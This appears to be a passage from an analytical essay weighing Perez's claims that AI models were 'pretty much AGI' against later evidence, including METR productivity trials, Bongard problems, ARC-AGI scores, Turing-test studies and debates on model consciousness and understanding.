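Perez's reply shows that needing outside structure isn't a flaw. Accountants have good intuitions about money, but companies still hire auditors and make accountants follow bookkeeping rules. A model that needs a harness could therefore still be an intuition machine. But the reply doesn't count against Marcus, who had already said he didn't regard harnesses as a failure. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication". Bookkeeping rules are also symbolic, so Perez's comparison partly supports Marcus's position.

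Their remaining disagreement is partly about credit and partly about the practical question of which rules a model can be trusted to follow and which need code to enforce them. A company might tell an agent in writing never to delete customer records, which works as long as the model reads the instruction correctly and obeys it. The company could instead withhold permission to delete the records. If the software enforces that restriction properly, the agent can't delete them whatever it decides to do, even if Perez is right that nobody can predict its reasoning.

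## What he says about AGI, and what later evidence shows

In December 2024, Perez reported that o1-pro, a version of OpenAI's o1 that uses more computing power per answer, failed easy visual puzzles. In January 2025, he said he expected AI to resemble Samantha, the talking operating system in the film *Her*. In March, the month after Anthropic released Claude 3.7, he wrote that "you pretty much have AGI" when debugging with the model feels like talking to a programmer.

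Of these, only the Samantha remark is a forecast, and "resemble" is a loose standard. The puzzle report is about a named model and a known kind of puzzle, so anyone with access to o1-pro could have tested it. The March remark is an impression of how a session felt, so no later result can disprove it. The feeling might still be evidence of something, though Perez himself gave some reasons for caution.

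### Debugging with Claude 3.7

In the same thread, Perez said that the model gets confused when code holds two solutions to one problem. For example, a theater's booking program might have an old routine for calculating discounts and a newer one meant to replace it. The model may correct the old routine while the program is using the new one, and then be unable to explain why the price is still wrong. In another thread that month, he warned of failures with unfamiliar libraries, which are packages of ready-made code.

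The warning about libraries weakens the AGI remark more than the other warning does. A competent programmer can soon use a new library by reading the manual and trying a few commands. If Claude 3.7 couldn't do that reliably, it resembled a programmer mainly on familiar tasks.

Other people's sessions varied. *Semicolon Error at Line Seven* describes Uzwyshyn's attempt in mid-March 2025 to have Claude 3.7 build an interactive dashboard of financial data, which he had expected to be straightforward. Ten months later, the developer Scott Shambaugh had a much stronger case. He wrote *AGI Happened on January 16, 2026* after Claude Code took 50 minutes to fix a bug that had been open for 15 years in a library with over a billion downloads a year. Shambaugh had already spent a full day on the bug and thought he needed at least another week.

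This is better evidence than a feeling, because other developers had tried to fix the bug and could check the solution. But it is one bug, and people are more likely to write about a spectacular success than an ordinary failure. The example also comes from programming, and a commenter on the forum post *AGI is Here* objected that coding is the area these systems were most designed for and that their competence drops sharply elsewhere.

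### What a conversation can show

Perez's remark resembles the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Language models can now pass versions of this test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that after five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person.

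Conversation tests a lot, because the user can ask about anything, follow up on a vague answer, or change the subject, and a machine with a small stock of prepared replies will soon fail. But a fluent machine can seem more capable than it is. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests discussed below, told Communications of the ACM that a good test needs an exact goal and a way to measure how close a system is to it. He thought the Turing test was instead "about deceiving people into believing they're talking to a human".

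Debugging is a better test than chat in one respect, since the program has to work at the end. But Perez's test was worse than Turing's in that he knew he was talking to a machine and had no human programmer to compare it with.

It can also be unclear who solved the problem. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, distinguishes a trained model from a "distributed system", such as a model and the person prompting it, considered together. If Perez notices the theater's second discount routine and tells Claude to delete it, the pair has fixed the bug. That doesn't show whether Claude could have fixed it alone, which is probably the more important question for AGI.

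How close any of this is to AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that needs a person to steer it through one kind of job is far from that. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* compares several definitions and finds that most require only performance comparable to humans, but all include working across many domains, adapting to changes and solving problems that weren't in the training data. Claude 3.7 could discuss many domains, but Perez's warning about unfamiliar libraries concerns the last requirement.

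He would find more support among four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI had already arrived. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think this conclusion is straightforward "by reasonable standards" if the comparisons are fair. Their argument relies on the fact that people credit one another with general intelligence based on behavior, conversation and problem-solving. In the university's account of the article, Johnson presents it as an answer to Turing's question.

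The comparison with people is partly fair. An employer who interviews an accountant for an hour can assume much that the interview didn't cover, such as her ability to read a chart and remember tomorrow what she learned today. Those abilities usually go together in humans, but language models often have some without the others, so an impressive hour of conversation with a model supports fewer conclusions.

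As one remedy, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a machine has to do a job, including any training for it, as well as a skilled person would over several days on an ordinary computer. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would rather drop AGI as a goal. They doubt that even humans are truly general, and consider the concept a flawed way to describe AI's future. If they are right, "pretty much AGI" is too vague to be worth arguing over, and it would be better to ask which jobs the model can do or learn.

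### How well developers judge their own speed

When Perez posted, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was running a good test of impressions like his. It ran the randomized trial in early 2025 and reported it that July in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants were experienced developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

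The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. After the trial, they still thought it had reduced the time by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to add. Those limits make it harder to explain why the developers misjudged the effect than why they slowed down. They were professionals judging their own work, some of it done with the same model Perez was using, and on average they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

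Still, the trial doesn't refute his remark. A human programmer new to the project might also slow an expert down with questions to answer and mistakes to correct, and nobody would conclude that the newcomer lacked general intelligence. But the trial does undermine the inference that work is getting done faster because using a model feels like working with a good programmer.

METR began a larger study in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helps a lot with those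 tasks, so the true saving was likely larger. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, though it is good evidence about Claude 3.7 and other models of its time.

### Bongard problems

The puzzles that o1-pro failed are named after Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist who published a hundred of them in the 1960s. Each has twelve small pictures, six on the left and six on the right. The solver has to find a rule that all the pictures on the left follow and none on the right do. In an easy one, every picture on the left might show a shape with a dot inside it, and every picture on the right a shape with a dot outside it. The shapes also differ in size, angle and outline, and the solver has to work out that these differences don't matter.

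A model may see the pictures correctly but not think of the rule, or it may misread a picture. If it puts one of the left-hand dots outside its shape, for example, the correct rule no longer fits, and a reasoning model that thinks for longer will just spend the time searching for another rule. One way to tell these failures apart is to describe the pictures in words. If the model then solves the puzzle, it had probably misread the pictures.

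Perez's report is plausible, and it is more informative than the AGI remark because it identifies a specific weakness. But a handful of failures can't show how often a model fails. Researchers were still studying the puzzles more than a year later. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) wrote that models had improved greatly on everyday images, but that Bongard problems rigorously test the human ability to reason visually in radically new situations. They used a neurosymbolic approach, the kind Marcus favors.

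By November 2026 the evidence was mixed. Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. One would expect this if models still sometimes put the dot on the wrong side of the line.

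The 73% is a share of the errors, so the models could still have read most images correctly. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, and a different selection could have given a different share. But the weakness Perez noticed in 2024 had evidently not disappeared.

The exam is also relevant to the March remark. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the top five models averaged 86%. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. A memorable debugging session likewise shows little about how poorly a model can perform.

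### New problems

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure something close to what the definitions in Brookings' comparison share. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, distinguishes skill from the ability to learn new skills. It argues that the belief that larger models will lead to AGI depends on defining AGI by skill.

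The same month as Perez's Bongard thread, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored as high as 87.5% on the original ARC test. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the next day, asked what the result meant. Part of the answer came in May 2025, when Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the o3 model OpenAI had since released scored 3% on a new version of the test.

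ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It puts the solver in small interactive environments where it must work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. The November 2026 figures below come from two posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (which quotes ARC Prize) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

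| Test | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

When Perez wrote that "you pretty much have AGI", leading models could do almost nothing on a test of learning unfamiliar rules, so by that measure the remark was premature. It would be much better supported in December 2026, although ARC's puzzles are small, tidy environments and developers had time to prepare for this kind of test. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also differ by 30 points, which shows how much the setup around a model can matter. That was part of the dispute between Perez and Marcus.

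### Samantha

In *Her*, Samantha talks naturally, sorts her user's email, sends things on her own initiative, remembers their life together and changes a great deal through experience. The comparison was already common when Perez made it. OpenAI demonstrated a conversational voice for GPT-4o in May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day. Natural conversation was therefore hardly a prediction by January 2025.

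Perez's claim about initiative was more of a forecast, and it has held up well. In December 2026 Fortune reported, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects, without waiting for a request.

Learning from experience is harder to judge. In April 2025 the software developer Manton Reece (2025) called this the big missing step. He wanted what his AI found in ten minutes of research to go back into the model for later. An assistant can usefully save notes and reread them, but that isn't the same as learning. An assistant that remembers details such as the name of its user's dentist resembles Samantha only a little, because she outgrows her user by the end of the film.

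### Consciousness and understanding

Samantha also says she has feelings, and her user can judge this only by her words and behavior. In January 2025, Perez posted language models' accounts of their own consciousness. Scientific American explains the question of whether such models are conscious as "whether it feels like something, from the inside, to be them".

What a model says about whether it is conscious is weak evidence either way, because its answers change easily with its training and the prompt. Its training data include many human descriptions of inner life, so it could write a convincing one whether or not it has an inner life. Developers can train a model to deny being conscious, or to say that it isn't sure. A few rounds of suggestive questions can also lead a model that normally denies being conscious to claim that it is.

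*The Logical Impossibility of Consciousness Denial* (2025) draws on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to argue that a system without consciousness can't make a valid judgment about its own conscious state, so a denial of consciousness can never be a valid judgment. That seems too strong if "valid" means true, because a sign that reads "this sign is not conscious" is correct even though the sign has made no judgment. Even if the argument works, it only rules out denials as evidence and gives no reason to believe a model's claim to be conscious.

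Posting such accounts doesn't commit Perez to the view that models are conscious or understand what they write. Understanding is a separate question from consciousness. Chen and colleagues give two main accounts of understanding, one based on what a system can do and the other on what it has inside. They treat conscious experience as an optional extra requirement.

They illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% right. The other uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time, and gets 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. By test scores, the first program understands falling better, but someone who looked at how the programs work would choose the second, because its formula captures how distance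 depends on time.

A debugging session shows only a model's behavior. Evidence from the internal workings of language models is mixed on whether they understand. *Does AI Understand the World?* takes Othello-GPT as a reason to think that they do to some extent. Researchers trained this small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board, and found that its internal activity tracked the pieces' positions.

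The computer scientist Keyon Vafa told the Harvard Gazette in *Does AI understand?* (2025) that any notion of AGI would have to involve a good model of the world, and that current language models lacked one. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues trained a model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, even though the street map implied by its answers was full of streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.
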